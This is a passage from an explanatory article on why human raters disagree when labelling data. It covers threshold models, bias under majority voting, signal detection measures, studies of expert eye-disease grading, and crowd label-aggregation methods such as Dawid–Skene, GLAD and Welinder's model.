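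Engineers have studied the same arrangement with electronic detectors and model nerve cells in place of raters. In *Point singularities and suprathreshold stochastic resonance in optimal coding*, McDonnell, Stocks and colleagues considered devices that all receive the same signal, add their own random noise, and switch on if the result exceeds a threshold. They searched for the thresholds that make the number of active devices most informative about the signal. Without noise, every device should have a different threshold. As the noise grows, the best thresholds take fewer distinct values. In a very large group, once the noise exceeds about 0.91 of the signal's standard deviation, all the devices should have the same threshold. The noise alone then makes the devices switch on at different signal strengths, so varying the thresholds adds nothing useful.

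Ambiguity in raters' perception corresponds to the noise, so diverse thresholds should help most when people perceive the items similarly. But McDonnell and colleagues could choose the thresholds, while a researcher has to accept the ones raters already have. If those are widely scattered, or all at one end of the scale, the vote shares may still be uninformative.

A researcher can also use the formula for p in reverse, to estimate from a comment's share of yes votes how far it is above the average threshold. A share of 84% means the comment is one total spread above, and 98% means it is about two above. This ranks comments properly only if they are about equally ambiguous. A comment 1.0 above the average threshold with a total spread of 2 gets 69% yes votes, fewer than the 76% for a comment only 0.5 above it with a spread of 0.71. Estimating the share also takes more raters than a majority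 label does. Three raters can produce only four different shares, and with 20 raters and a true share of 76%, the observed share still varies by about 10 percentage points between samples.

The share of raters who say yes estimates the proportion of people who would say yes, and the researcher needs further assumptions to turn it into a probability that the correct label is yes. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats the share as that probability and studies its calibration, meaning whether outcomes given a 70% probability are true 70% of the time. In the threshold model, the probability also depends on the number of raters. Assume again that true strengths follow a standard bell curve around the cut-off, that the average threshold is at the cut-off, and that σ_p = σ_t = 0.5. If two of three raters say yes, the probability that the comment's true strength is above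 the cut-off is about 71%. If 20 of 30 do, the share is the same but the probability is over 95%. If all three of three raters say yes, the share is 100% but the probability is 96%.

Two papers add evidence that AI systems learn better from the full set of votes. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, compared training methods on several language and image datasets. Training on the distribution of votes beat training on combined labels, and even on expert-approved ones, when the dataset was large and each item had many judgments from good raters. Otherwise, a mixture of expert labels and vote distributions generally predicted the expert labels best. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, concluded from theory that a model can learn faster from all the votes if it accurately represents how people produce them. Learning from combined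 labels is slower but more robust to errors in that representation. The advantage of vote shares may therefore be small with three hurried votes per comment.

### Does a majority vote inflate bias?

Bias from features that shouldn't count affects labels under any scheme, but Narimanzadeh and colleagues argue that majority voting makes it worse. A majority vote discards the minority's answers, which can be up to a third of all answers with three raters and nearly half with many. The researchers suspect that this exaggerates the bias, though they concede in a footnote that it could also reduce it.

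If three raters vote independently and each says yes with probability p, the chance of a yes majority is 3p² − 2p³. Suppose a bias lowers p by 5 percentage points for every rater. For an evenly contested comment, p falls from 50% to 45% and the chance of a yes majority falls from 50% to 42.5%, so majority voting enlarges the shift from 5 points to 7.5. For a clearly toxic comment, p falls from 95% to 90%, but the chance of a yes majority falls only from 99.3% to 97.2%.

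A result from Singer and colleagues explains the difference. One rater's vote decides the majority only when the other raters are evenly split, so a small change in that rater's chance of saying yes matters only then. If each of three raters says yes with probability p, the other two split with probability 2p(1 − p). If all three raters' chances shift by the same small amount, the majority's chance of saying yes shifts by 6p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 1.5 at p = 50% and drops below 1 when p is under 21% or over 79%. So a majority of three enlarges small biases on contested comments and shrinks them on clear ones. Both effects are stronger in larger majorities, but the enlargement covers a narrower range of comments. With 15 raters, the factor at p = 50% is about 3.1.

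The effect on a whole dataset is more modest. Take the same bell curve of comments as before, with both spreads at 0.5, and suppose an irrelevant feature adds 0.2 to everyone's perceived strength. Among comments with that feature, single votes raise the proportion labelled toxic by about 6.5 percentage points, and a majority of three raises it by about 7.2. That is a slight inflation. But if the researcher could measure average perception perfectly and apply the cut-off to it, the increase would be 7.9 points. Random disagreement partly hides the bias in single votes, and a majority vote removes some of that disagreement. The claim that majority voting inflates bias is therefore true in comparison with single votes, but not in comparison with the bias in μ itself. (Simulations that set votes against comparisons are a separate test.)

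Singer and colleagues also report that majority voting amplified bias in synthetic crowds of fewer than 15 raters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because individual raters' yes-rates did not differ between the two groups of items on average, so there was no gap for the majority to amplify. Half the items in each group were truly positive, and raters were equally accurate on positive and negative items, so each rater said yes to half of each group on average.

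The proposed remedy adjusts the vote share required for a yes separately for each group, until the groups' yes-rates differ by no more than a chosen amount. It lost less accuracy than a rival method that flips finished labels, probably because finished labels no longer show which items had close votes. But equal yes-rates are the right goal only if there is reason to think the groups' comments are equally toxic. If people who mention a minority group do write more abuse, forcing the rates to match will mislabel some of that abuse.

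### Temperature scaling and kinds of disagreement

The loss of vote shares also affects how confident an AI classifier should be. A classifier computes a score for each label, then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before the conversion. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and one below 1 makes them more extreme, but neither changes which label is most likely. Developers usually choose the temperature that best fits a set of items with one label each.

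Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that if those labels are majority votes, calibration can make a classifier's confidence match individual raters' answers less well. In their artificial example, raters split 70 to 30 on every item in one group, so the majority label is always the same. Temperature scaling set the temperature to 0.62, which made the classifier more confident. Its calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against the answers of randomly drawn raters.

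Fitting the temperature to the vote distribution avoids this problem, and so does fitting it to one randomly chosen answer per item. Tao and colleagues found that the two methods did equally well in tests on four image and language benchmarks. This is probably because one random rater says yes with probability p, so single answers reproduce the vote shares on average over many items. A majority vote of three raters says yes with probability 3p² − 2p³, which turns 70% into 78%, and a majority vote of many raters turns it into nearly 100%.

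The harm from fitting a temperature to single labels depends on how much people disagree. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to vote shares in nine set-ups. Fitting to vote shares matched the raters better in all nine, as expected, since the test also used vote shares. The difference on a measure of squared error averaged 0.079 for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, where people often disagree, but only 0.003 for photographs of everyday objects. Fitting to single labels doesn't always do harm. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), scaling moved the paper's own model further from the raters' answers but brought three simpler models closer to them.

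Uma and colleagues tested whether the cause of disagreement matters by applying a different version of temperature scaling to five datasets in which people disagreed for different reasons. Their classifiers learned from vote distributions and, during training, learned a separate set of temperatures for each item. This was meant to let a classifier recognise items on which people were likely to disagree, lower its confidence on them, and give them less influence on its training. Cross-entropy in the table measures the mismatch with the raters' votes, so lower is better.

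| Dataset | Main source of disagreement | Accuracy, without → with | Cross-entropy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scenes | Overlapping labels | 85.0% → 86.3% | 1.671 → 1.656 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | Ambiguous language | 80.0% → 80.0% | 1.268 → 1.547 |
| First or repeat mentions in text | Ambiguity and carelessness | 93.0% → 93.0% | 0.467 → 0.395 |
| Small photographs | Blurry images | 66.6% → 63.9% | 1.109 → 1.223 |
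| Misogyny in Arabic tweets | Raters' viewpoints | 77.8% → 76.8% | 0.586 → 0.636 |

Accuracy improved significantly only for the outdoor scenes, where a picture could show both a "street" and the "inside city" and raters had to pick one. Results were mixed for ambiguous language. For the misogyny labels, where the raters' own views caused most of the disagreement, the method significantly worsened the match with their votes.

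Uma and colleagues suggest that a classifier can detect from a picture that two labels apply, but can't detect a rater's background from a tweet. This is plausible but incomplete, because the method also failed when the cause was blurriness, which is visible in a photograph. If the three misogyny raters differed mainly in their thresholds, they would split on moderately misogynistic tweets and agree on the rest, and a classifier could in principle learn that pattern from the tweets alone. It had only 674 tweets, with three votes on each, which may have been too few. Most kinds of disagreement had only one dataset, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the cause of disagreement from those of dataset size, number of raters and type of task.

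## Telling threshold differences from ambiguity in the data

The votes on a single tweet can't show whether the three misogyny raters had different thresholds or read the tweet differently. A strict rater tends to be strict about every tweet, so it helps to compare the raters' votes across many tweets.

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 comments and disagree about 30. This could happen in either of these ways:

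| | Different thresholds | Different readings |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20 | 35 |
| Both say no | 50 | 35 |
| Only Ana says yes | 30 | 15 |
| Only Ben says yes | 0 | 15 |
| Agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If Ana and Ben differ only in that her threshold is lower, every disagreement is a yes from her and a no from him. If they share a threshold but read the comments differently, the disagreements go both ways. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance much as Fleiss' kappa does, is the same in both cases, so a low coefficient doesn't show why raters disagree.

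Missing answers can also lower a coefficient. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined emotion labels for 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One of the three raters had labelled only 184 passages. That rater's agreement with one of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 over the whole book and 0.39 over the 184 passages. If blanks are counted as noes, a rater who skips items can look very strict, so the researcher should separate the two first. The other two raters also agreed more on those 184 passages than on the rest, so the passages were probably easier, and 0.39 should not be treated as a corrected figure for the whole book.

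### Yes-rates, nesting and comparisons

To find out why raters disagree, the researcher should first have several of them label the same items. The set needs many borderline items, because labels on a comment that everyone finds vicious don't show where each rater's threshold lies.

The next step is to compare how often each rater says yes. In the first column of the table, Ana says yes to 50 comments and Ben to 20. If each of the 30 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points, but not one of 30.

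Raters in large projects rarely all label the same items, but a researcher can still compare each rater with others who labelled the same ones. Öhman and colleagues did this for GoEmotions, a dataset in which 82 raters could attach several of 27 emotions to each text. For each text a rater labelled, they subtracted the average number of labels the other raters chose from the number that rater chose, then averaged the differences. Of the 76 raters with enough data, the middle half were within about 0.1 labels of their co-raters. The most generous rater chose almost two extra labels per text. Receiving more emotional texts can't explain this difference, because the co-raters saw the same texts.

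Different yes-rates suggest different thresholds, but they don't show that raters agree on which items are stronger. To test for that agreement, the researcher can check whether the yeses are nested. If only thresholds differ, every comment that a strict rater labels toxic should also be labelled toxic by every more lenient rater. A comment that only the stricter of two raters labels toxic breaks this pattern.

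Questionnaire researchers use the same check. *The Attitudes to Ageing Questionnaire* describes it for pairs of questions, one of which is harder to agree with than the other. A person who agrees with the harder question but not the easier one commits a Guttman error. Here, strict raters take the place of hard questions and comments take the place of respondents. Loevinger's coefficient compares the number of errors with the number expected if the two raters' answers were unrelated:

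H = 1 − observed errors / expected errors

In the first column, Ben says yes to 20 comments and Ana says no to half of all comments, so chance would produce 10 errors. There are none, so H is 1. In the second column, chance would produce 25 errors and there are 15, so H is 0.4. Kappa is the same in both columns.

Real data will usually fall in between, and it helps to read the comments that break the nesting. If most of them are sarcastic, raters probably disagree about sarcasm in particular. Öhman and colleagues found something similar in GoEmotions. Raters differed in how they treated neighbouring emotions, even after the analysis allowed for how many labels each rater used overall. One threshold per rater would not explain why a rater might, for instance, often combine joy with excitement but keep sadness and grief apart.

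Finally, the same raters should compare pairs of items from the set. If they differ only in their thresholds, they will put each pair in the same order. The two items in a pair need to be fairly close in strength, since almost everyone would rank a death threat above a mild joke.

In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, a rater correctly orders two items whose true strengths differ by d with probability Φ(d / (√2 σ_p)). If two comments are half a point apart and σ_p = 0.5, that probability is 76%. Two raters then give the same order 64% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from guessing. With σ_p = 0.1, they almost always agree.

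| Source of disagreement | Yes-rates | Nesting of yeses | Comparisons of close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold diversity | Differ | Holds | Raters agree |
| Perception ambiguity | Similar | Breaks, mostly on borderline items | Raters give opposite orders |
| Comparison ambiguity | No effect | No effect | Many answers of "equal", or guesses |
| Careless answers | Depend on the rater's habits | Breaks even on obvious items | Errors even on obvious pairs |

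A few very easy items and pairs are therefore worth including, as a check for carelessness.

### When some answers are known

If some items have known right answers, the researcher can measure skill and strictness separately with signal detection theory. The hit rate h is the share of truly positive items that a rater says yes to, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of truly negative items that the rater says yes to. Sensitivity and criterion are then:

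d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

λ = −½(Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. A higher d′ means the rater tells positive items from negative ones better. A λ of zero means the rater's threshold is midway between the average positive item and the average negative one, and a positive λ means the threshold is stricter than that.

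| | h | f | Φ⁻¹(h) | Φ⁻¹(f) | d′ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second rater | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

The two raters distinguish the items equally well, but the second misses half of the positive items because they are stricter. If half the items are positive, the first rater is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. Retraining the second rater to notice more would be a mistake, but a clearer instruction about where to draw the line might help.

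Researchers need both rates. If they test raters only on comments known to be toxic, they learn h but not f, and a hit rate of 50% could come from a strict threshold or from poor perception. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* makes this point about laboratory studies that repeatedly show people the same faint image with nothing to compare it to. The test set also has to be reasonably large. With 43 negative items, an f of 0.023 is a single false alarm, and with no false alarms the formula gives an infinite d′. Analysts often avoid the infinite value by adding 0.5 to the number of yeses and 1 to the number of items.

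λ is harder to compare between raters when their d′ differs, because the formulas express both in units of the rater's own noise, a choice that *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* calls essentially arbitrary. Suppose the second rater's perceptions become twice as noisy but the threshold doesn't move. The hit rate stays at 0.50 and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.16, so d′ falls to 1 and λ falls to 0.5. The lower λ makes the rater seem more lenient, even though the threshold is the same.

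The yes-rates, the nesting check and the comparisons don't need known answers. A researcher who also wants d′ and λ for a subjective construct could survey the population about a few items, as for recalibration. A cheaper substitute is the majority vote of the other raters, leaving out the rater under test. But λ then measures strictness relative to the pool, so a uniformly strict pool would look unbiased. A rater who understands the comments in a way that few others do would get a low d′, even if that understanding is reasonable. (Statistical models can also estimate thresholds and item strengths together from the votes alone.)

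### Content labellers at Facebook

At Facebook, an expert in the written policy supplies the known answers. Bakalar and colleagues mainly want to know whether labellers there apply the same standard to posts from different groups of users.

Bakalar and colleagues measure a labeller's threshold from the average harmless post, so their threshold t equals λ + d′/2. It is 1 for the first rater in the table and 2 for the second. They then calculate the implied threshold, which is the probability that a post exactly at the labeller's threshold really breaks the policy. If φ is the share of all posts that break it, their formula can be written as:

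implied threshold = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) e^(−λd′))

If 10% of posts break the policy, the implied threshold is 10% for the first rater and 45% for the second. Someone who removes a post with a 10% chance of being bullying acts as if leaving up a violation were nine times as bad as removing a harmless post. At 45%, the ratio is 1.2. If labellers' decisions imply a threshold of 10% for one group's posts and 45% for another's, they are treating the first group more harshly, and the company can decide whether it has any reason to want this difference.

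Bakalar and colleagues prefer this to comparing error rates, because easy posts distort error rates. A group that posts many birthday wishes will have a low false-alarm rate however harshly labellers treat its borderline posts. Their method reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it starts from the same error rates. For example, a labeller with h = 0.84 and f = 0.16 on 100 violations and 100 harmless posts has a d′ of 2 and a λ of 0. Adding 100 birthday wishes that nobody flags halves the false-alarm rate to 0.08, which raises d′ to 2.4 and λ to 0.2, although the labeller hasn't changed. The implied threshold moves less, from 50% to 45%, because it also takes account of the lower share of violations. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that the model gives wrong estimates when posts fall into three clusters, such as obviously harmless, obviously violating and ambiguous.

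Facebook built the method into Fairness Flow, an internal toolkit it launched in 2018. According to the company's article *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), the tool separates how hard a group's posts are to label from differences in labellers' thresholds. Use of the tool was optional at the time, and the article gives no results for actual labellers. Facebook also acknowledges that the expert labels may be biased.

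A low d′ for one group's posts is hard to interpret, since the posts may be difficult to judge or labellers may be rushing because they care less about getting them right. A difference in thresholds is easier to act on. Bakalar and colleagues suggest nudging individual labellers who are too strict or lenient. If labellers as a whole lean one way, they recommend reviewing the guidelines and how the company selects labellers.

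### Eye specialists and plus disease

The clearest evidence that experts can perceive the same thing but set different thresholds comes from the diagnosis of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind babies born too early. Doctors look for plus disease, in which blood vessels in the retina are abnormally wide and twisted, because whether they treat the baby often depends on it. They classify each eye as normal, pre-plus or plus, so every doctor needs two thresholds.

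Experts have long disagreed about these categories. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes a 2007 study in which 22 experts classified 34 images and were unanimous on only four. When the researchers merged normal and pre-plus into one category, the experts were unanimous on seven.

Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, looked for the pattern behind such disagreements. Eight experts, each with more than 10 years of experience, classified a set of 100 images and another of 34. Each image also had a reference diagnosis, based on three independent graders and the original eye examination. The experts matched the reference on 80–94% of the 100 images but on only 29–79% of the 34. Weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between normal and plus as worse than one between neighbouring categories, averaged 0.30 and ranged from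 0 to 0.75.

The researchers then arranged the images by the experts' average classification. Each expert was consistently stricter or more lenient than the others, as if each had personal cut points for pre-plus and plus. In a statistical model with one severity level per image and one leniency level per expert, both factors were highly significant. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation in scores in one set of images and 66% in the other.

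Those percentages don't show how much the cut points contributed, because most of the variation could come from real differences between the images. The severity order also came from the experts' own classifications. A separate measure of how each expert perceived the images would be more convincing. Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) provided one in a companion paper.

In the companion study, six experts classified the 34 images and also compared them in pairs, judging which eye had more severe disease. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method from chess. Weighted kappa for the classifications averaged 0.27 (range 0.06 to 0.63), while the correlation between two experts' rankings averaged 0.84 (range 0.74 to 0.93). On the set of 100 images, a group of graders that included non-experts produced rankings with an average correlation of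 0.97.

The kappa of 0.27 and the correlation of 0.84 can't be compared directly as levels of agreement, because they are different measures. Kappa falls when one expert is consistently stricter than another, but this doesn't affect correlation. Correlation can also be high when experts often disagree about close pairs, as long as they agree about distant ones.

The change of measure may explain part of the gap between 0.84 and 0.27. Suppose two experts' perceptions of severity follow bell curves and correlate at 0.84, and both experts divide the images at the same midpoint. They would then agree on about 82% of images, which gives a kappa of about 0.63, still far above 0.27. The comparison is rough because the study used three categories and weighted kappa, but different cut points probably explain much of the remaining gap. Momentary lapses may also explain some of it, because a classification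 can be a single glance, whereas an expert's ranking draws on several comparisons of each image, which average out the lapses.

A fairer test would label the same number of each expert's top-ranked images "plus" and calculate kappa for the new labels. If kappa rose well above 0.27, different cut points would be the main reason for the original disagreement.

### Have experts' cut points moved?

Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in another paper, *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, compared experts' classifications of the same 34 images in 2007 and 2016. The average score was higher in 2016 for 30 of the 34, with fewer images classified as normal and more as plus. The two groups ranked the images in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. Experts in 2016 evidently diagnosed plus disease at an earlier stage, but saw relative severity in much the same way. This doesn't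 show that individual doctors changed their minds, since the people recruited in 2016 may already have been readier to diagnose it. Either way, labels from different years may not mean the same thing, even when experts made them.

Choi, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in Plus Disease Identified Using a Deep Learning-Based Retinopathy of Prematurity Severity Scale*, tried to locate doctors' cut points in ordinary practice. An AI model scored severity from 1 to 9 in photographs of 168 eyes, all from babies whom one of 11 examiners had diagnosed with plus disease and begun to treat. The scores ranged from 1.1 to 9.0, with a median of 8.5, and one examiner routinely diagnosed plus disease in milder cases than the others. Some examiners were also inconsistent in their own diagnoses. An outside score is useful when there are no known answers, but it has to include cases the examiners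 judged negative, because an examiner's average score among positive diagnoses depends partly on how ill that examiner's patients are. These examiners had also looked directly into the babies' eyes, so they may have seen things that the photographs didn't show.

A study in Norway shows why a shared set of items matters. One region had treated more babies than known risk factors could explain, which suggested that its doctors might have a low threshold for plus disease. The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026) reports that all 15 ophthalmologists who make these treatment decisions in Norway graded the same 180 images. Doctors at that region's treatment centre tended, if anything, to diagnose plus disease less often than the Norwegian reference standard. They knew about the regional differences beforehand and may have been more cautious than usual, but the result still counts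 against a low threshold as the explanation for the region's high treatment rate.

### Disagreement near a boundary

The Norwegian doctors agreed well on clearly normal eyes and clear cases of plus disease, but less well near the boundaries between categories. This pattern is not necessarily further evidence of personal cut points, although Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) draw that kind of conclusion about another dataset in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each of which three raters labelled hateful, offensive or normal.

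The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the training portion. Muhumuza and colleagues then examined 950 disputed posts from the test portion and found that every rater chose hateful or offensive, rather than normal, on 42.6% of them. They consider this clustering consistent with raters having different thresholds for hate.

Disagreement that clusters near the boundary is consistent with threshold differences, but ambiguous perception would produce the same clustering. A small difference in how two people perceive a post changes the label only if the post is near a boundary. Suppose the raters' total spread is 0.5 points. Three raters will split 75% of the time on a post exactly at the boundary and about 7% of the time on a post one point above it. These figures are the same whether the spread comes entirely from thresholds or entirely from perception.

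Muhumuza and colleagues also report that raters disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hateful ones and 35.5% of normal ones. The differences are statistically significant, but any source of disagreement could produce a higher rate for offensive posts, because "offensive" is the middle category. Raters can move an offensive post into the category on either side, while a hateful or normal post has only one neighbouring category.

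Their best additional evidence comes from the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels. On the posts that split between hateful and offensive, raters who chose different labels highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap was 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.568 for raters who chose the same label, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation. But the highlights don't show how much weight raters gave each word, so they can't establish that the raters perceived equal amounts of hate. Ana and Ben could both highlight "damn" and "as usual" and still give those words different weights, which is a difference in perception.

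Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters per post they can't distinguish threshold differences from noise. That is true for a single post, but their dataset records who gave each label, and 106 of the raters labelled at least 50 training posts each. They trained a model with a separate output for each of those raters but averaged the outputs before testing it. Without collecting new labels, a researcher could instead compare how often each rater chose "hateful" with how often others did on the same posts, as Öhman and colleagues did for emotions, and check whether the same rater usually chooses "hateful" when two disagree. To confirm that raters perceive the posts in the same order, the researcher would have to ask some of them to compare pairs of posts.

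## Correcting votes for each rater's threshold

If raters differ mainly in their thresholds, a researcher can keep the yes-or-no question and allow for the differences when combining the answers. The table includes the two raters from the signal detection example, one stricter than the other, and adds a lenient third. All three distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones equally well.

| Rater | Yes to toxic comments | Yes to harmless comments | A yes multiplies the odds of "toxic" by | A no divides them by |
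|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Strict | 50% | 2.3% | 22 | 2 |
| Lenient | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | 22 |

The strict rater says yes to toxic comments about 22 times as often as to harmless ones, so their yes is strong evidence that a comment is toxic. A lenient rater's yes is much weaker evidence. Suppose half of all comments are toxic and raters make their mistakes independently. If one of three strict raters says yes, the comment has an 85% chance of being toxic, even though the other two say no. If two of three lenient raters say yes, the chance is 15%.

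Researchers seldom know these rates in advance, so they have to estimate them from the same votes they want to correct.

### Two error rates per rater

Dawid and Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It describes each rater by a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024), in *Peerannot*, set out the usual procedure, which for yes-or-no labels comes to this:

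1. Label every item by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate the share of toxic items, π, and each rater's h and f.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each item is toxic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities in place of the labels, until they stop changing.

Step 3 starts from the overall odds and multiplies them by one factor per vote, as in the table:

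odds of "toxic" = π/(1 − π) × (h/f for every yes) × ((1 − h)/(1 − f) for every no)

A strict rater gets a low h and a low f, so the method can represent strictness as well as skill. This helps most when raters are biased in the same direction. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three to seven votes per item. The Dawid–Skene method recovered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote, and 8.7 to 10.8 points more when raters missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms. Some of the simulated raters were usually wrong, which favours any method that can detect them. Without those raters, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

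The simulated data also met the method's assumptions. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that the Dawid–Skene model implies a rater is equally accurate on every item in a class. If a death threat and a faint sneer both count as toxic, a rater would be as likely to miss one as the other.

When this assumption fails, you can see it in the pattern of votes. Suppose raters are always right about half the items and right 68% of the time about the rest, for an overall accuracy of 84%. Three raters will split on 33% of items, but if they were 84% accurate on every item, they would split on 40%. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, found this kind of mismatch in two real datasets, one of five dentists checking about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay and one of nearly 200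 online raters judging whether one sentence follows from another. In both, the Dawid–Skene model predicted too many items with middling numbers of yes votes.

Giving each item its own difficulty brought the predictions much closer. For the X-rays, models with separate accuracies for each dentist on decayed and healthy teeth also fitted much better than models with only one accuracy per dentist, as one would expect if dentists differ in how readily they report decay.

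### Skill without a threshold

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, which combines a rater's skill α with an item's easiness β:

P(correct vote) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A rater with a skill (α) of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, and 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. A rater with a negative α tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps because they misunderstood the question.

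Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper probably reverses the ratio of good to bad raters. It describes 25 good raters for every bad one, but majority vote would almost never fail with such a crowd, and an error rate of 11.2% fits 25 bad raters for every good one. In a test on 160 photographs of smiles, GLAD agreed with experts 78.1% of the time on whether the smile was one of enjoyment, compared with 71.9% for majority vote.

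GLAD can't represent a threshold, because its formula is the same whether the true label is yes or no. If half the comments are toxic, the strict and lenient raters in the table are both right 74% of the time, so GLAD would give them the same skill. On a comment of average difficulty, a yes from either rater would multiply the odds that the comment is toxic by about 2.8. The correct multiplier is 22 for the strict rater and 2 for the lenient one.

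A related risk, which Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) warn of in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, is that estimates of ability may be biased against raters whose views are valid but uncommon. If Ana understands a kind of insult that most raters miss, a model that measures skill by agreement with other raters will give her votes less weight on the comments where she is most useful.

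### Skill, threshold and strength together

In 2010, Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, put all three into one model. It is the same threshold model as before, except that each rater j has their own amount of noise in perception (with standard deviation σⱼ) as well as their own threshold tⱼ. For an item of strength x:

P(yes) = Φ((x − tⱼ) / σⱼ)

If a rater's noise and threshold are both 0.5, the rater says yes 84% of the time to an item with a strength of 1 and 16% of the time to an item with a strength of 0.

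When items differ in more than one way, x becomes a list of numbers and each rater has a weight for each number, much as Ana and Ben weighted swearing and digs differently. Welinder and colleagues divide each rater's weights and threshold by that rater's noise and call the results wⱼ and τⱼ, so a large wⱼ indicates a consistent rater. The probability of a yes becomes Φ(wⱼ·xᵢ − τⱼ), where wⱼ·xᵢ is the weighted sum for item i.

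The votes' log-likelihood measures how well a set of values explains the data:

Σ [ yᵢⱼ log Φ(wⱼ·xᵢ − τⱼ) + (1 − yᵢⱼ) log(1 − Φ(wⱼ·xᵢ − τⱼ)) ]

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if rater j said yes to item i and 0 if not, and the sum covers every vote. Welinder and colleagues add terms that penalise implausible values. They assume that the items form two equally large groups, with strengths centred on −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 within each. They also assume that the τⱼ scatter widely around zero and the weights around 1. To find the values with the highest total, they alternate between raters and items:

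1. Hold the item strengths fixed, and adjust every rater's wⱼ and τⱼ in small steps that raise the total.
2. Hold the raters' values fixed, and adjust the item strengths in the same way.
3. Repeat both steps until the total stops rising, usually within 20 rounds.

Step 1 provisionally treats the current strengths as correct, so a rater who says no to fairly strong items gets a high threshold. In step 2, a yes from that rater raises an item's strength more than a yes from a lenient rater.

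In this model, noise is a property of the rater, not the item. The model can therefore explain a split vote by placing the comment near the raters' thresholds, but it cannot directly represent one comment as more ambiguous than another of the same strength. Extra dimensions help if the disagreement comes from features that recur across comments.

### Ellipses, birds and greebles

Welinder and colleagues first simulated 4 to 20 raters labelling 500 images. As the number of raters grew, the model's estimates of raters and images approached the true values. Its labels were slightly but consistently better than those of majority vote, Dawid–Skene and GLAD. These results are expected because the simulated data followed the model's assumptions.

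GLAD did worse than majority vote once they raised the standard deviation of the thresholds above about 0.8, on a scale where the two groups of images are centred on −1 and +1. They attribute this to GLAD's lack of a threshold. A plausible mechanism is that majority vote counts all raters equally, so strict and lenient raters' mistakes offset each other, while GLAD gives more weight to raters who agree with its current labels. If slightly more raters are strict than lenient, the first labels lean towards no, the strict raters get higher skill estimates, and the next labels lean further towards no.

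The clearest test of the threshold estimates used 180 blurry ellipses. Twenty raters from an online marketplace picked out the ones that were more vertical than horizontal. The researchers knew every angle, so they could calculate each rater's d′ and λ from the right answers. These values agreed well with those the model had inferred from the votes alone. But the ellipses were evenly spread over all angles, so half of them were more vertical than horizontal, as the model assumes. The test doesn't show how well the method would estimate thresholds if only one item in ten were positive.

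In another test, raters looked for indigo buntings in 200 photographs, half of which showed the similar blue grosbeak, and the model again beat the simpler methods.

Two further experiments concern weights more than thresholds. The researchers told some raters to sort computer-generated figures called greebles into two classes by height, and others to sort them by colour. From the votes, the model recovered two groups of raters that matched the instructions. The colour instructions were unclear, so a few raters had the classes the wrong way round. The model identified these raters and reversed their answers.

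For the waterbird test, 40 raters said whether each of 240 photographs showed a duck. Of these photographs, 100 showed a duck, 100 showed geese or grebes, and 40 showed no clearly visible bird.

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.3% |
| GLAD | 60.4% |
| Welinder and colleagues' model | 75.4% |

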